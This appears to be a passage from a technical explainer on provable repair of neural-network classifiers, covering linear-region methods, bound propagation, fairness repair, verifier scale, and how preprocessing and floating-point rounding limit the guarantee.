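Finding the pieces is easy when the region is a line. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, present the ExactLine algorithm, which works through the network one layer at a time. Within a piece, the argument of a ReLU changes linearly from s at one end to t at the other. If s and t have opposite signs, it crosses zero s/(s − t) of the way along. In the example, 1 − x goes from 1 to −1, so it crosses zero halfway, at x = 1. ExactLine cuts the line at every such crossing and treats each piece as a new line for the next layer.

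With l ReLU layers of d units each, the number of pieces can grow as fast as d to the power l. In practice most ReLUs never switch along a given line, and ExactLine often finishes within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

For two-dimensional regions, the SyReNN tool stores each piece as a polygon, listing its corners in order around the edge. If a ReLU's argument is positive at some corners and negative at others, SyReNN cuts the polygon in two along the straight line where the argument is zero. Sotoudeh and Thakur ran it on eight two-dimensional slices of a collision-avoidance network's input space. Each slice contained about 31,000 to 39,000 pieces, which SyReNN found in 10 to 13 seconds. SyReNN uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the corners can be slightly misplaced. A strict proof needs exact fractions or a second pass at higher precision.

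Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried higher dimensions and found the overhead too large. A polygon's corners, listed in order, show where its edges are, but in higher dimensions the algorithm must also track the faces of every piece and how they meet. There are also more pieces. For a region of dimension n and a network with m neurons, Sotoudeh and Thakur give the expected number of linear regions as proportional to mⁿ, so each extra dimension multiplies it by roughly m, and in the worst case the number is exponential.

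The limit of two dimensions is practical rather than mathematical. Stargalla and colleagues list more than a dozen algorithms that enumerate or count linear regions, many of them designed for any number of inputs. Fu and Li applied one such method to a three-dimensional region of a small collision-avoidance network, with five hidden layers of 25 neurons, and found 87 linear regions where its advice was wrong. But Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with a single hidden layer, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network unless a widely believed conjecture is false. The result allows the number of inputs to grow, so it doesn't rule out fast algorithms for lines and polygons.

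A high-dimensional region can also have too many corners to list, even if the network is linear on the whole region. A box in d dimensions, which lets each of d numbers vary independently within an interval, has 2^d corners. If 20 numbers vary, the box has about a million corners. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so no computer could list the corners of a box that lets all of them vary.

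Fu and Li avoid listing corners by using *linear-programming duality*, in a method that adds small patch networks to the original one. The same idea works for a head. Describe a piece by its flat sides, as all inputs x with

a(1)·x ≤ t(1), …, a(n)·x ≤ t(n).

On this piece the lead is a linear function q·x + r, where q and r depend linearly on the head's weights and biases. The lead is at least γ on the whole piece exactly when there are nonnegative multipliers p(1), …, p(n) such that

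q = −(p(1)·a(1) + … + p(n)·a(n)) and

r − (p(1)·t(1) + … + p(n)·t(n)) ≥ γ.

If multipliers satisfying these conditions exist, the lead is at least γ throughout the piece. For any x in the piece, q·x equals minus the sum of the terms p(j)·(a(j)·x), and each of these terms is at most p(j)·t(j), so q·x + r is at least the left-hand side of the last condition. Conversely, by duality, suitable multipliers exist whenever the lead is at least γ throughout the piece.

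In the repaired example, the piece from 1 to 2 has lead 1.1x − 1 and sides x ≤ 2 and −x ≤ −1. The multipliers 0 and 1.1 satisfy both conditions with γ = 0.1.

The multipliers enter the linear program as extra unknowns. A box in d dimensions has only 2d sides, so describing it by its sides stays manageable even when it has too many corners to list. However, the program still needs a separate set of multipliers for each competing label in every linear region, so duality doesn't help when there are too many regions.

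### APRNN's alternative

APRNN, the 2023 tool by Tao and colleagues, changes the network until the whole input region lies within one linear region, which avoids enumerating linear regions. After that, only the corners of the input region need checking.

Tao and colleagues show why this is needed with a small network whose output must stay between 0 and 0.4 for every input from 1.5 to 3. A repair that constrains only the two ends makes the output 0.35 at 1.5 and 0.4 at 3, but 0.532 at 2, where one of the ReLUs switches on. APRNN first changes the hidden layer's weights and biases so that this ReLU doesn't switch on until 3. The network is then linear from 1.5 to 3, and a second linear program adjusts the output layer to bring both ends within the limits.

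To make a network linear on a region, APRNN picks a reference point, such as one of the corners, and records which ReLUs are active at that point. It then requires every ReLU to be in the same state at all the corners. If the layers before a ReLU are linear on the region, the ReLU's input is a linear function of the network's input, so if it has the same sign at every corner, it has that sign throughout the region. To keep these conditions linear in the unknowns, each linear program may change the weights of only one layer, along with the biases of that layer and the later ones. For a deep network, APRNN solves several such programs, from the front of the network to the back.

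The same approach works on the example with two segments. Raising the bias of the second ReLU from 1 to 2 makes the second feature ReLU(2 − x), which stays on for all x between 0 and 2. The features now form a single segment from (0, 2) to (2, 0), so checking the two ends is enough. With the old head, the lead becomes 3 − 1.4x, which is at least 0.2 throughout the region, so the head does not have to change. However, the second feature has changed for every x below 2, including inputs outside the region. At x = −1, for example, it rises from 2 to 3.

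APRNN therefore does not keep the backbone frozen. Feature vectors stored before the repair are no longer valid, and neither are earlier proofs about other images unless the new linear program includes those images. The method can also fail to find a repair that exists, because it must keep every ReLU in one state, which is a stricter requirement than giving the right label. Its running time is polynomial in the number of corners, which suits a region defined by a few images but not a box in thousands of dimensions.

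In return, APRNN can handle some activation functions that are not piecewise linear. Hardswish, for example, is zero for arguments below −3, equals its argument above 3, and is curved in between. APRNN forces every argument in the region out of the curved part. This works for any activation function that has linear pieces.

### Why transformers have no finite set of key points

Vision transformers normally contain three operations that are not piecewise linear. One is GELU, the usual activation function in their two-layer networks. It multiplies its argument by the probability that a standard normal random variable is smaller than that argument. Its values at −1, 0 and 1 are about −0.16, 0 and 0.84, whereas a linear function with the same values at −1 and 1 would give 0.34 at 0. GELU is not linear on any interval, so dividing the region more finely does not produce pieces on which it is linear.

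Self-attention uses the *softmax* function to compute the proportions in which it mixes vectors. Softmax takes the exponential of each vector's score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. If there are two vectors and the first one's score exceeds the second's by s, the first gets the proportion 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is a curved function of s. The scores are products of quantities that both depend on the image, which adds more curvature.

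*Layer normalization* subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, then divides by their standard deviation. Apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the output always has the same length, so it lies on a sphere. As the input moves along a straight line, the output generally follows an arc. Learned scaling factors then stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, which is also curved.

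This curvature rules out key points altogether. Even if the owner checks a million points on an arc, the arc bulges out beyond the straight line between any two neighbouring points. A linear head's flat boundary can cut off part of that bulge and misclassify it while leaving every checked point on the correct side. Standard vision transformers apply layer normalization just before the head, so their final feature vectors lie on a surface curved in this way. Each vector is then a corner of the convex hull, so checking some of them cannot guarantee that the head is right on the rest.

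For this reason, Sotoudeh and Thakur restrict region repair to piecewise-linear activation functions and suggest handling others with sound approximations. For a transformer, the owner has to find a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain all the features of the region, and require the head to be correct everywhere in that set.

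## Bounding the features of a region that cannot be computed exactly

### Enclosures

An *enclosure* is a set that is certain to contain all the features of a region. The owner first computes an enclosure E from the frozen backbone, then looks for a head that gives the correct label the highest logit at every vector in E.

The repaired network is correct on the whole region because every input in the region has a feature vector in E, and the new head is correct on all of E. This proof does not depend on how the backbone computes its features, so it holds for transformers as well as ReLU networks.

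A repair may still exist even if no head is right on all of E. E usually contains vectors that the backbone never produces from the region, and these can rule out heads that are right on every true feature vector. Only vectors outside the convex hull of the true features can do this, because a head that is right on the true features is also right on their hull.

### Interval bounds

*Interval bound propagation* gives every neuron a lowest and a highest possible value, and computes each layer's intervals from those of the layer before. A small network from *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* shows the steps. Its input x1 lies between 0 and 8, and x2 between −1 and 1. Two hidden neurons compute

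z1 = x1 + 6x2 and z2 = x1 − 6x2,

and the ReLU turns these into the features h1 and h2. The output is y = 1 − 0.1h1 − 0.1h2.

1. The lowest possible z1 is 0 − 6 = −6 and the highest is 8 + 6 = 14. The same limits hold for z2.
2. After the ReLU, h1 and h2 both lie between 0 and 14. The enclosure is a square box.
3. The output therefore lies between 1 − 2.8 = −1.8 and 1.

The true minimum of y is −0.6. y could equal −1.8 only if both features were 14, but h1 reaches 14 only when x2 is 1, and h2 only when x2 is −1. Intervals can't rule out −1.8 because they don't capture the fact that the two neurons share an input.

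A box is often easier to describe by its centre and its radius, which is half its width in each direction. Passing the box through a linear layer with weights W applies the layer to the centre and multiplies the radius by the absolute values of W. In the example, the radii 4 and 1 become 4 + 6·1 = 10 for both neurons. Deviations that would partly cancel in the real network always add up in the bounds, so boxes tend to widen with every layer.

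Intervals also work for operations that are not piecewise linear. When a softmax divides attention between two vectors, and the first vector's score minus the second's is between −1 and 1, the first gets a weight between 0.27 and 0.73. If two numbers are each known to lie in an interval, their product lies between the smallest and largest of the four products of the intervals' endpoints.

### Linear bounds

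*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of shared inputs by bounding each neuron with linear functions instead of constants. Let a ReLU's argument z range from a negative number l to a positive number u. As Ma and colleagues explain, its output then satisfies

kz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope k between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line through the ReLU's values at l and u.

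In the example l is −6 and u is 14, so the upper bounds are

h1 ≤ 0.7(x1 + 6x2) + 4.2 and h2 ≤ 0.7(x1 − 6x2) + 4.2.

When we add them, x2 cancels, and h1 + h2 is at most 1.4x1 + 8.4. Since x1 is at most 8, the sum is at most 19.6 and y is at least −0.96. This bound is much closer to the true minimum of −0.6 than the interval bound of −1.8. In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the inputs remain.

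Two lines bound a curved function such as GELU or softmax over the relevant interval, one staying above the curve and the other below it. The narrower the interval, the closer the lines can be to the curve.

### The condition on the head

Suppose the enclosure is a box, and let c now stand for its centre and r for its vector of radii. Every vector in the box is c + e, where each entry of e is at most the matching entry of r in absolute value. For one rival label, let d be the correct label's column of weights minus the rival's, and β the difference of their biases. The correct label's lead is then

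d·c + d·e + β.

The worst e takes each entry at its limit, with the sign opposite to that of the matching entry of d. This lowers the lead by r·|d|, where |d| is the list of absolute values of d. The head is right on the whole box, with margin γ, exactly when

d·c − r·|d| + β ≥ γ

for every rival label. The middle term penalizes weight on features that vary widely across the region, so it pushes the solver towards features that fog hardly affects.

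Extra unknowns make this condition linear, as they did for the 1-norm. The owner adds a vector t and requires

t ≥ d, t ≥ −d and d·c − r·t + β ≥ γ,

where the first two conditions hold entry by entry. Any t that satisfies them is at least |d|, and r has no negative entries, so the original condition follows. Conversely, if the original condition holds, t = |d| satisfies all three. The problem is therefore still a linear program, and with a fixed box it excludes no head that is right on that box.

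A head with 768 features and 1,000 labels needs 999 × 768 = 767,232 of these extra unknowns for each correct label. They depend only on the pair of labels, so all regions with the same correct label share them. PRoViT's reduced program needs fewer extra unknowns. It can replace the old maximum logit m with an upper bound on the old logits over the whole box, and require a lower bound on the new correct logit to exceed that upper bound. This condition is stricter because the two bounds may come from different corners of the box.

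A *Lipschitz bound* gives a ball instead. It is a number L such that moving the input by a distance s moves the feature vector by at most Ls. If every input in the region is within distance ρ of x₀, all the features lie in a ball around g(x₀) of radius R = Lρ. Writing c for g(x₀), the condition becomes

d·c − R‖d‖₂ + β ≥ γ,

where ‖d‖₂ is the ordinary length of d. The largest drop in the lead is R‖d‖₂, which occurs when e points directly against d. This is a *second-order cone constraint*. It is convex and standard solvers handle it efficiently, but it is not linear.

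For a ReLU network without skip connections, multiplying together each layer's largest stretching factor gives a valid L, but usually a very large one. The input radius can also be large. If each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph may change by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, the photograph can move a distance of about 1.5.

### What a loose enclosure costs

In the earlier example, the features are h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(1 − x), for x from 0 to 2. If the head gives the correct label a lead of h1 + h2 − 0.5, that lead is 0.5 up to x = 1 and x − 0.5 after that, so the network is right for every x in this range.

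Interval bounds put h1 between 0 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1. The resulting box has a corner at (0, 0), where the lead is −0.5. No x produces that vector, because h1 is zero only at x = 0, where h2 is 1. The head needed no repair, but the weights have no effect at (0, 0), so the linear program has to raise the bias difference by 0.5 plus the margin, which affects every other image too.

The loose box can also make the program infeasible. Suppose another image has the features (0.2, 0.2) and needs the other label. The old head gives the region's label a lead of −0.1 on this image, so it classifies both the image and the region correctly. But the image's feature vector lies inside the box, and no head can give both labels the highest logit at the same point.

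Other enclosures of the same region give different results:

| Enclosure | Lowest lead of the old head |
|---|---|
| True features | 0.5 |
| Box | −0.5 |
| Ball around the features of x = 1, with L = √2 | −1.5 |
| Linear bounds with slope k = 0 | −0.5 |
| Linear bounds with slope k = 1 | 0.5 |
| Five boxes, one for each fifth of the region | 0.1 |

With k = 1, the lower bound on h2 is 1 − x, which gives the exact minimum. A verifier can tune such slopes for the score being bounded. In repair, that score depends on the head, which the solver has not yet found, so the best slope is not known in advance. The owner could keep several lower bounds, or alternate between tuning the slopes and solving for the head.

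Cutting the region into pieces works more generally. The box for each piece shrinks with the piece, at least for the continuous operations in ordinary networks. So if some head has a positive lead on the whole region, a fine enough cut will let the linear program find a repair, apart from rounding errors. Halving the length of the pieces on a line of fog densities only doubles their number, but if every pixel varies, halving the range of each of the 150,528 pixel values splits the region into 2^150,528 pieces.

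### ProF

The closest existing implementation is ProF, the tool from *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*. It repairs networks that make yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000. The aim is *individual fairness*, which means that people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender, race or age, should get the same prediction. Each person in the repair set therefore has a region that contains everyone similar to them.

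ProF first updates the backbone with 200 steps of gradient descent to shrink the boxes around the features, while an ordinary classification loss on at most 500 training examples helps preserve accuracy. It then freezes the backbone, computes linear bounds on the features with the auto_LiRPA library, and solves for the change to the last layer with the smallest 1-norm.

This last step needs integer variables because fairness allows either prediction, provided the output has the same sign on the whole region. A linear program cannot express this choice between signs. For example, if a single feature v lies between −1 and 1, the heads v + 1.5 and v − 1.5 are both fair, since the first is always positive and the second is always negative. Their average is v, which changes sign and is therefore unfair. The average of any two solutions of a linear program is also a solution, so no linear program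 can have exactly the fair heads as its solutions.

ProF gives each region a variable Z that must be 0 or 1. With a lower bound LB and an upper bound UB on the output, and a very large constant M, it requires

LB ≥ −M(1 − Z) and UB < MZ.

The output must be nonnegative if Z is 1 and negative if Z is 0. The result is a *mixed-integer linear program*, which is NP-hard in general, but the number of integer variables depends on the number of regions, not the size of the network. When the owner already knows the label, as with the foggy street signs, Z is fixed in advance and the problem becomes an ordinary linear program.

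The linear bounds describe a slanted shape rather than a box, so the box condition does not apply. ProF therefore uses linear-programming duality, with two multipliers for each input and two for each feature. A backbone with 768 features would need 302,592 multipliers per rival label if every number in a photograph could vary, but only 1,538 for a line of fog densities, where a single number varies.

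The tighter bounds lead to smaller repairs. In the network with inputs x1 and x2, making the output nonnegative on the whole region takes a total weight change of about 0.129 with the box and 0.098 with the linear bounds. With the exact features it would take 0.075. Linear bounds also gave smaller changes and higher accuracy than boxes on the real datasets.

The experiments use four datasets of personal records: Adult (48,842 records), Bank Marketing (45,211), Compas (6,172) and German Credit (1,000). Each repair set has 100 people. The table shows averages over nine combinations of a dataset and one protected attribute. An input counts as unfair if some similar input gets a different prediction. GRFT, the strongest competitor on these fairness measures, adjusts the network by gradient descent, without a guarantee.

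| | Original | GRFT | ProF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair inputs in the repair set | 9.22% | 2.78% | 0% |
| Unfair inputs in the full dataset | 10.56% | 3.02% | 0.43% |
| Unfair inputs among 100,000 random ones | 4.79% | 1.31% | 0.33% |
| Accuracy lost, in percentage points | – | 3.32 | 2.27 |

ProF took 18 seconds on average. In six more tests, people counted as similar could also differ slightly in another attribute, such as one hour of work per week. ProF again removed all unfairness from the repair sets, and it reduced the unfair share of the full datasets from 6.68% to 0.52%.

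These results support the method only on a small scale. When only gender may change, for instance, the region is a short list of inputs that the owner could check one by one without any enclosure. The paper does not state the sizes of its networks, which come from earlier work on fairness verification. They are probably small, because the researchers checked infinite regions with an exact mixed-integer method, and Ma and colleagues put the limit of exact solver-based verification at hundreds of neurons. ProF also trains its backbone to keep the boxes small, and the boxes of a frozen backbone may not be.

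### How large a backbone verifiers can bound

Ma and colleagues estimate that methods based on relaxed bounds work on networks of up to about 100,000 neurons. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give more recent evidence in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on thirteen tools in an annual competition between verifiers. The best tools combine linear bounds with *branch and bound*, which splits a problem into smaller cases whenever the bounds are too loose.

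The vision transformers in the competition's image-classification benchmark are tiny, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, two or three layers and three attention heads. They classify 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes with about 60% accuracy. They use batch normalization instead of layer normalization, which makes them easier to bound because batch normalization only multiplies and shifts by constants after training. Every pixel value may change by 1/255. The overall totals of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, imply that it settled at least 82 of the 200 properties, each within about 100 seconds. The benchmark leaves out properties that simple linear bounds can prove, so the tool's success rate on unselected images would probably be higher.

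By comparison, the standard vision transformer with 768 features has twelve layers and about 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many. The competition includes no transformer trained on ImageNet.

Verification has gone further on convolutional networks. On two residual networks with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters and 100 labels, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 properties and found counterexamples to 33. Another benchmark uses TinyImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel images and 200 labels. With changes of up to 1/255 per pixel value, the better of its two networks classifies 41.9% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer stable for 28.4% of all test images. The developers had trained these networks to be easy to verify, unlike an ordinary ImageNet backbone.

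The largest ImageNet classifier in the competition is VGG16, with 138 million parameters. Its 18 properties allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. The winner must have settled at least one of them, given its overall score, but those that vary a single pixel are far easier than those that vary the whole image.

Large networks are easier to analyze when few inputs vary. One benchmark contains image generators joined to networks that judge their output, with up to 68 million parameters and, in some cases, vision transformers. Only five inputs vary, within small ranges. The two leading tools each settled 20 of the 21 properties, proving 8 and finding counterexamples to 12. A line of fog densities has only one varying input, so it is more like this case than one in which every pixel varies.

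Even so, a proof in the competition concerns the output of one fixed network. Repair is harder because it needs bounds on all 768 features that are tight enough for a head not yet chosen. Software errors also matter, since a wrong bound would invalidate the repair's guarantee. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth.

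*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes transformer and VGG16 benchmarks with the same networks and perturbations as in 2026. Building a verifier has become much easier, though. Vibecheck, which took second place in 2026, was built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. There is no evidence yet that verifiers can compute useful feature bounds for a full-size ImageNet transformer when every pixel may change, even by 1/255. Bounding the features along a line of fog densities is more realistic, provided that the bounds on short pieces of the line stay tight through all twelve layers.

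## What the guarantee covers when the backbone is frozen

### The full statement

Suppose the linear program has returned a new head for the foggy-sign network. Write prep for the software that turns an image file into the grid of numbers the network receives, g for the frozen backbone and h′ for the new head. The point repair guarantees that

for every listed image x with correct label c, the largest entry of h′(g(prep(x))) is the logit of c.

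"Every" here means only the images in the repair set. The remaining symbols stand for one particular version of the preprocessing, the backbone weights and the head. The statement also depends on the arithmetic used, because computers round most of the numbers they produce. Nawas and colleagues define repair for inputs that are already vectors and for networks that compute with real numbers, so their definition leaves out the preprocessing and the rounding. An owner who installs the network in cars has to consider both. A region repair replaces the list of images with an infinite set of inputs and depends on the same conditions.

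### Changes that void the guarantee

The guarantee most clearly stops applying when the backbone is updated. The linear program used stored feature vectors, and even light fine-tuning changes the vectors that the backbone produces for the listed images. The head may still classify all of those images correctly, but this is no longer proven.

A change in preprocessing is easier to overlook. Software libraries decode JPEG files slightly differently, partly because some use a faster approximation of the underlying transform. They also offer several ways to fill in pixels when resizing. *SysNoise* (2023) measures how much ImageNet accuracy networks lose when the deployed system differs from the one used in training. The table gives the losses for two of these networks, in percentage points.

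| Change | Vision transformer (ViT-Base) | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Another image decoder, average | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Another resizing method, average | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Another resizing method, worst | 0.74 | 1.69 |
| Conversion through another colour format | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 16-bit numbers | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| 8-bit integers | 1.12 | 0.06 |
| All changes combined | 2.89 | 3.95 |

The combined figure for ResNet-50 includes the effect of a change in its pooling layer. In *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) report that decoding and resizing have an effect of 1 to 5 points on a ResNet-50.

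These are net losses, so more labels may have changed than the figures show. Repaired images are probably more vulnerable than ordinary ones, because the standard program makes the smallest change to the head that meets the conditions. This leaves the correct label's score exactly γ above its closest rival's for at least one repaired image, and often for many. Resizing such an image slightly differently can undo its repair.

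The owner should therefore recheck the repair after each kind of change:

| Change | Finite repair set | Region |
|---|---|---|
| New backbone weights | Run every listed image again, and solve again with new features if any fails | Recompute the key points or the enclosure |
| New decoder or resizing method | Run the original image files through the new software | Rebuild the region from the new pixel values, then recompute |
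| Fewer bits per number | Run the converted network on every listed image | Bound the rounding error over the whole region, or verify the converted network |
| New chip or software library | Run the list on the new system, several times if results vary | Check that the margin still exceeds the rounding error |

Drawdown and generalization have to be measured again in every case. If the cars use several decoders, the owner can put every decoded version of each photograph in the repair set, and the proof covers them all.

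### Rounding errors

Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of binary digits, so a sum can depend on the precision and on the order of the additions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Parallel chips may also add the same numbers in a different order on each run. The model file does not determine the result, because ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks, leaves out too many implementation details, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

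For the head, a standard bound shows how large the margin should be. Let u be the largest relative error of a single operation, which is 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) for 32-bit numbers and 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) for 16-bit numbers. When the head computes a logit from 768 features, each term goes through at most 769 roundings. If no number becomes too large or too small for the format, the error in the logit is at most

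769u/(1 − 769u) × (|v(1)w(1)| + … + |v(768)w(768)| + |b|),

whatever the order of the additions. Suppose the sum in brackets is 20. In 32-bit arithmetic the logit is then off by less than 0.001, and the lead of one label over another by less than 0.002, so a margin of 0.01 is ample. In 16-bit arithmetic the bound is about 12 per logit, which is useless, although actual errors are usually far smaller.

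The backbone also introduces rounding errors, which shift the feature vector. If the repair set is finite, the owner can avoid calculating the effects of rounding by running the deployed network on every image in the set. If the system always performs the same operations in the same order, passing this check proves that the repair works on those images.

Running a network on individual images cannot prove a guarantee for a whole region of images. A program can prove that every image within a given distance of a test image gets the same label, but a proof that assumes exact arithmetic can be false when the network runs in rounded arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested such a program on three normally trained classifiers. It found false proofs only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in 32-bit arithmetic, and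 between 0.0004 and 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic. A search over ordinary test images found none at the distances people normally certify, 0.141 to 0.3.

He then tampered with a digit classifier by adding a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and adjusting the output layer's biases to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but the large numbers cause large rounding errors. Accuracy stayed at 98.33%, and at least 24 of the program's 9,549 proofs were false. After a similar change to a classifier of small colour photographs, at least 370 proofs, or 7.9%, were false. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly, which fooled every verifier they tested. Rounding is thus a minor problem for an owner who trained the backbone, but a more serious one for an owner who downloaded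 it from a stranger. In both cases, a sound region repair needs a margin larger than the greatest rounding error anywhere in the region.

Nawas and colleagues use Gurobi, a commercial solver that by default accepts solutions that violate a condition by up to 0.000001. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* explains that this limit does not adjust to the size of the numbers in the problem. The company also warns that solutions to numerically difficult problems can miss by more. A margin of 0.0000001 would therefore be too small to guarantee the correct label, since the solver could still accept a tie or even a narrowly wrong label.

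Very large weights can also make a repair fail in 16-bit arithmetic, where the largest number is 65,504. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model repaired networks that decide which clinical requests can go to automated planning and which a person should see. Some of its edits set weights to 100,000 or more, and all of those edits failed in 16-bit arithmetic. In most of these failures, the network sent every request to automated planning, including all those a person should have seen. These edits were not minimal repairs of a head, but a linear program can also return huge weights if the features of two images are nearly identical.

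### Rounding the solved weights

Converting the repaired head to 8-bit integers moves each weight to the nearest point on a grid. If the points are a distance s apart, each weight moves by at most s/2. The lead depends on two columns and two biases, so it changes by at most

s × (|v(1)| + … + |v(768)| + 1).

If s is 0.004 and the absolute values of the features add up to 600, the worst-case shift is 2.4 logits. The errors mostly cancel, so a typical shift would be nearer 0.05, but even that is too much for an image with a margin of 0.01. The owner could instead require the solver to choose weights from the grid, but the problem then becomes an integer program, which is NP-hard in general.

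Wurm finds a similar divide for whole networks. In his version of the repair problem, the owner may change at most k parameters and wants correct outputs for every input in a region. If the new values must come from a finite grid, he proves that the problem lies in Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP that contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, some condition holds?" If the new values can be any real numbers within linear constraints, he places the problem in ∃∀ℝ, which contains questions of the same form about real numbers and polynomial inequalities. He conjectures that in both cases the problem is complete for its class, meaning as hard as any problem in it. Repair tools usually search over real numbers and round afterwards. Wurm remarks that this replaces one problem with the other, and that developers should state which one their tool solves.

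The polynomials arise because unknown weights in successive layers multiply one another. Wurm shows that they also arise when the weights are slightly uncertain, as on analog chips. Deciding whether tiny errors in the parameters can produce an unsafe output is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for networks with no nonlinear functions.

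Freezing the backbone makes the problem easier. Suppose the backbone is a ReLU network and no head meets the conditions on a region with margin γ. By Helly's theorem, some set of at most n + 1 of these conditions is contradictory, where n is the number of unknowns in the head. Given the inputs that produce those conditions, a checker can run the inputs through the backbone and confirm the contradiction in polynomial time. Repairing only the head, with no limit on how many of its weights may change, is therefore in co-NP, as is verifying a fixed network.

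### On the list, near it and elsewhere

A point repair proves only that the network gives the correct output for the listed images. It doesn't prove that the network is correct on images near them, or rule out that the repair made its outputs worse elsewhere. People can easily take "provably repaired" to cover all three.

A margin also guarantees the label for nearby feature vectors. As with the ball-shaped enclosure, a rival cannot overtake the correct label within a distance of the lead divided by ‖d‖₂, where d is the correct label's column of weights minus the rival's. Hsu and colleagues certify a radius of this kind for text classifiers. The radius is measured from the vector that enters the repaired layer, so it does not directly cover changes to the text.

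For photographs, the guarantee becomes much weaker when converted from feature space to pixel space. If the lead is 0.1 and ‖d‖₂ is 2, the radius in feature space is 0.05. If the backbone can stretch distances by a factor of 1,000, the safe radius in pixel space is 0.00005. Changing one pixel value by a single brightness step moves the photograph by about 0.004, so the certified ball contains no other ordinary image. Visual similarity cannot replace such a bound, because *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) presents pairs of images that people cannot tell apart but whose features are very different.

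To limit harm elsewhere, the owner can list more images whose labels must not change, but the proof covers only the listed images. Tests on other inputs can miss rare errors. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, 14 of the 16 repairs made no correct decision wrong in initial tests. A search of about 20 million further requests per repair found no broken decisions for 12 of those 14 and one each for the other two.

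### Why not use a lookup table?

A far simpler program offers the same guarantee as a point repair. It stores the two hundred images of foggy signs with their correct labels, compares every incoming image with them, and replaces the network's output with the stored label if it finds an exact match.

The table gives a stronger guarantee. It still works after the owner updates the backbone or converts it to 8-bit integers, as long as the stored images stay in the same format. It can hold any set of distinct images, including sets that no head can classify correctly. It doesn't change any other prediction, so its drawdown is zero by construction.

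Tao and colleagues compared such a table with their tool APRNN on three classifiers of handwritten digits. The repair set was 100 digits with artificial fog. They measured generalization on 9,000 other foggy digits and drawdown on 10,000 clean ones. APRNN changed inner layers here, so the comparison does not test last-layer repair.

| Network | APRNN drawdown | APRNN generalization | APRNN time | Table drawdown | Table generalization |
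|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 100 wide | 1.28 | 31.53 | 5 s | 0 | 0 |
| 9 layers, 100 wide | 2.72 | 19.13 | 92 s | 0 | 0 |
| 9 layers, 200 wide | 1.38 | 24.69 | 372 s | 0 | 0 |

The table took less than a second to build and raised the time to classify 10,000 images from 0.2 to 0.26 seconds. Fu and Li's patch networks also scored zero on both measures, but took more than four hours to build for the largest network.

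The case for editing weights rests on the generalization column. A car will almost certainly never record exactly the same foggy photograph twice, so the lookup table would do nothing on the road, while a repaired network may recognise signs that nobody listed. The evidence for this benefit is experimental, because the proof covers only the listed images.

Region repair only partly answers the objection. Checking whether each incoming image lies inside a region in a table requires solving a linear program, which Tao and colleagues found slows classification considerably. A region also contains infinitely many images that nobody has stored. However, a real photograph taken in fog will hardly ever lie exactly on the line from a clean photograph to its foggy version.

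If fine-tuning ends with every listed image correct, it gives the same guarantee. The linear program also provides a proof that no smaller change to the permitted weights satisfies its conditions or, if it fails, a proof that no repair exists.

### What "no repair exists" means

If the linear program has no solution, no head can classify the repair set correctly with this backbone. A different backbone might make the repair easy.

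Two images are enough to show this. Let their feature vectors be v₁ and v₂, and let the first need label A and the second label B. Let d be the column of A minus the column of B. Label A must lead by at least γ on the first image and trail by at least γ on the second. The biases cancel when we subtract one lead from the other, which leaves

d · (v₁ − v₂) ≥ 2γ, and therefore ‖d‖₂ ≥ 2γ/‖v₁ − v₂‖₂.

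If the features are equal, the left side of the first inequality is zero and no repair exists. If they are nearly equal, a repair exists but needs large weights. With a margin of 0.1 and features 0.001 apart, ‖d‖₂ must be at least 200, and weights of that size can greatly shift the logits of other images. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* also presents such pairs, in which the images look nothing alike but have almost identical features. The backbone has discarded nearly all the information that distinguishes these images, and changing the head cannot recover it.

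Larger repair sets can be impossible to satisfy even if no two images have similar features, for example when the convex hulls of two labels' features overlap. In borderline cases the solver's result also needs checking. Gurobi's documentation gives the example of a number that must be at most 0 and at least 0.0000000001. No such number exists, but the solver may report that a solution exists because the gap is smaller than its tolerance. Gurobi recommends solving such a problem again with a tolerance of 0.000000001. To prove that a repair is impossible, the owner can use exact fractions to check the weighted sum of conditions that yields the contradiction, since every stored feature is an exact binary fraction.

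### A guarantee for images outside the repair set

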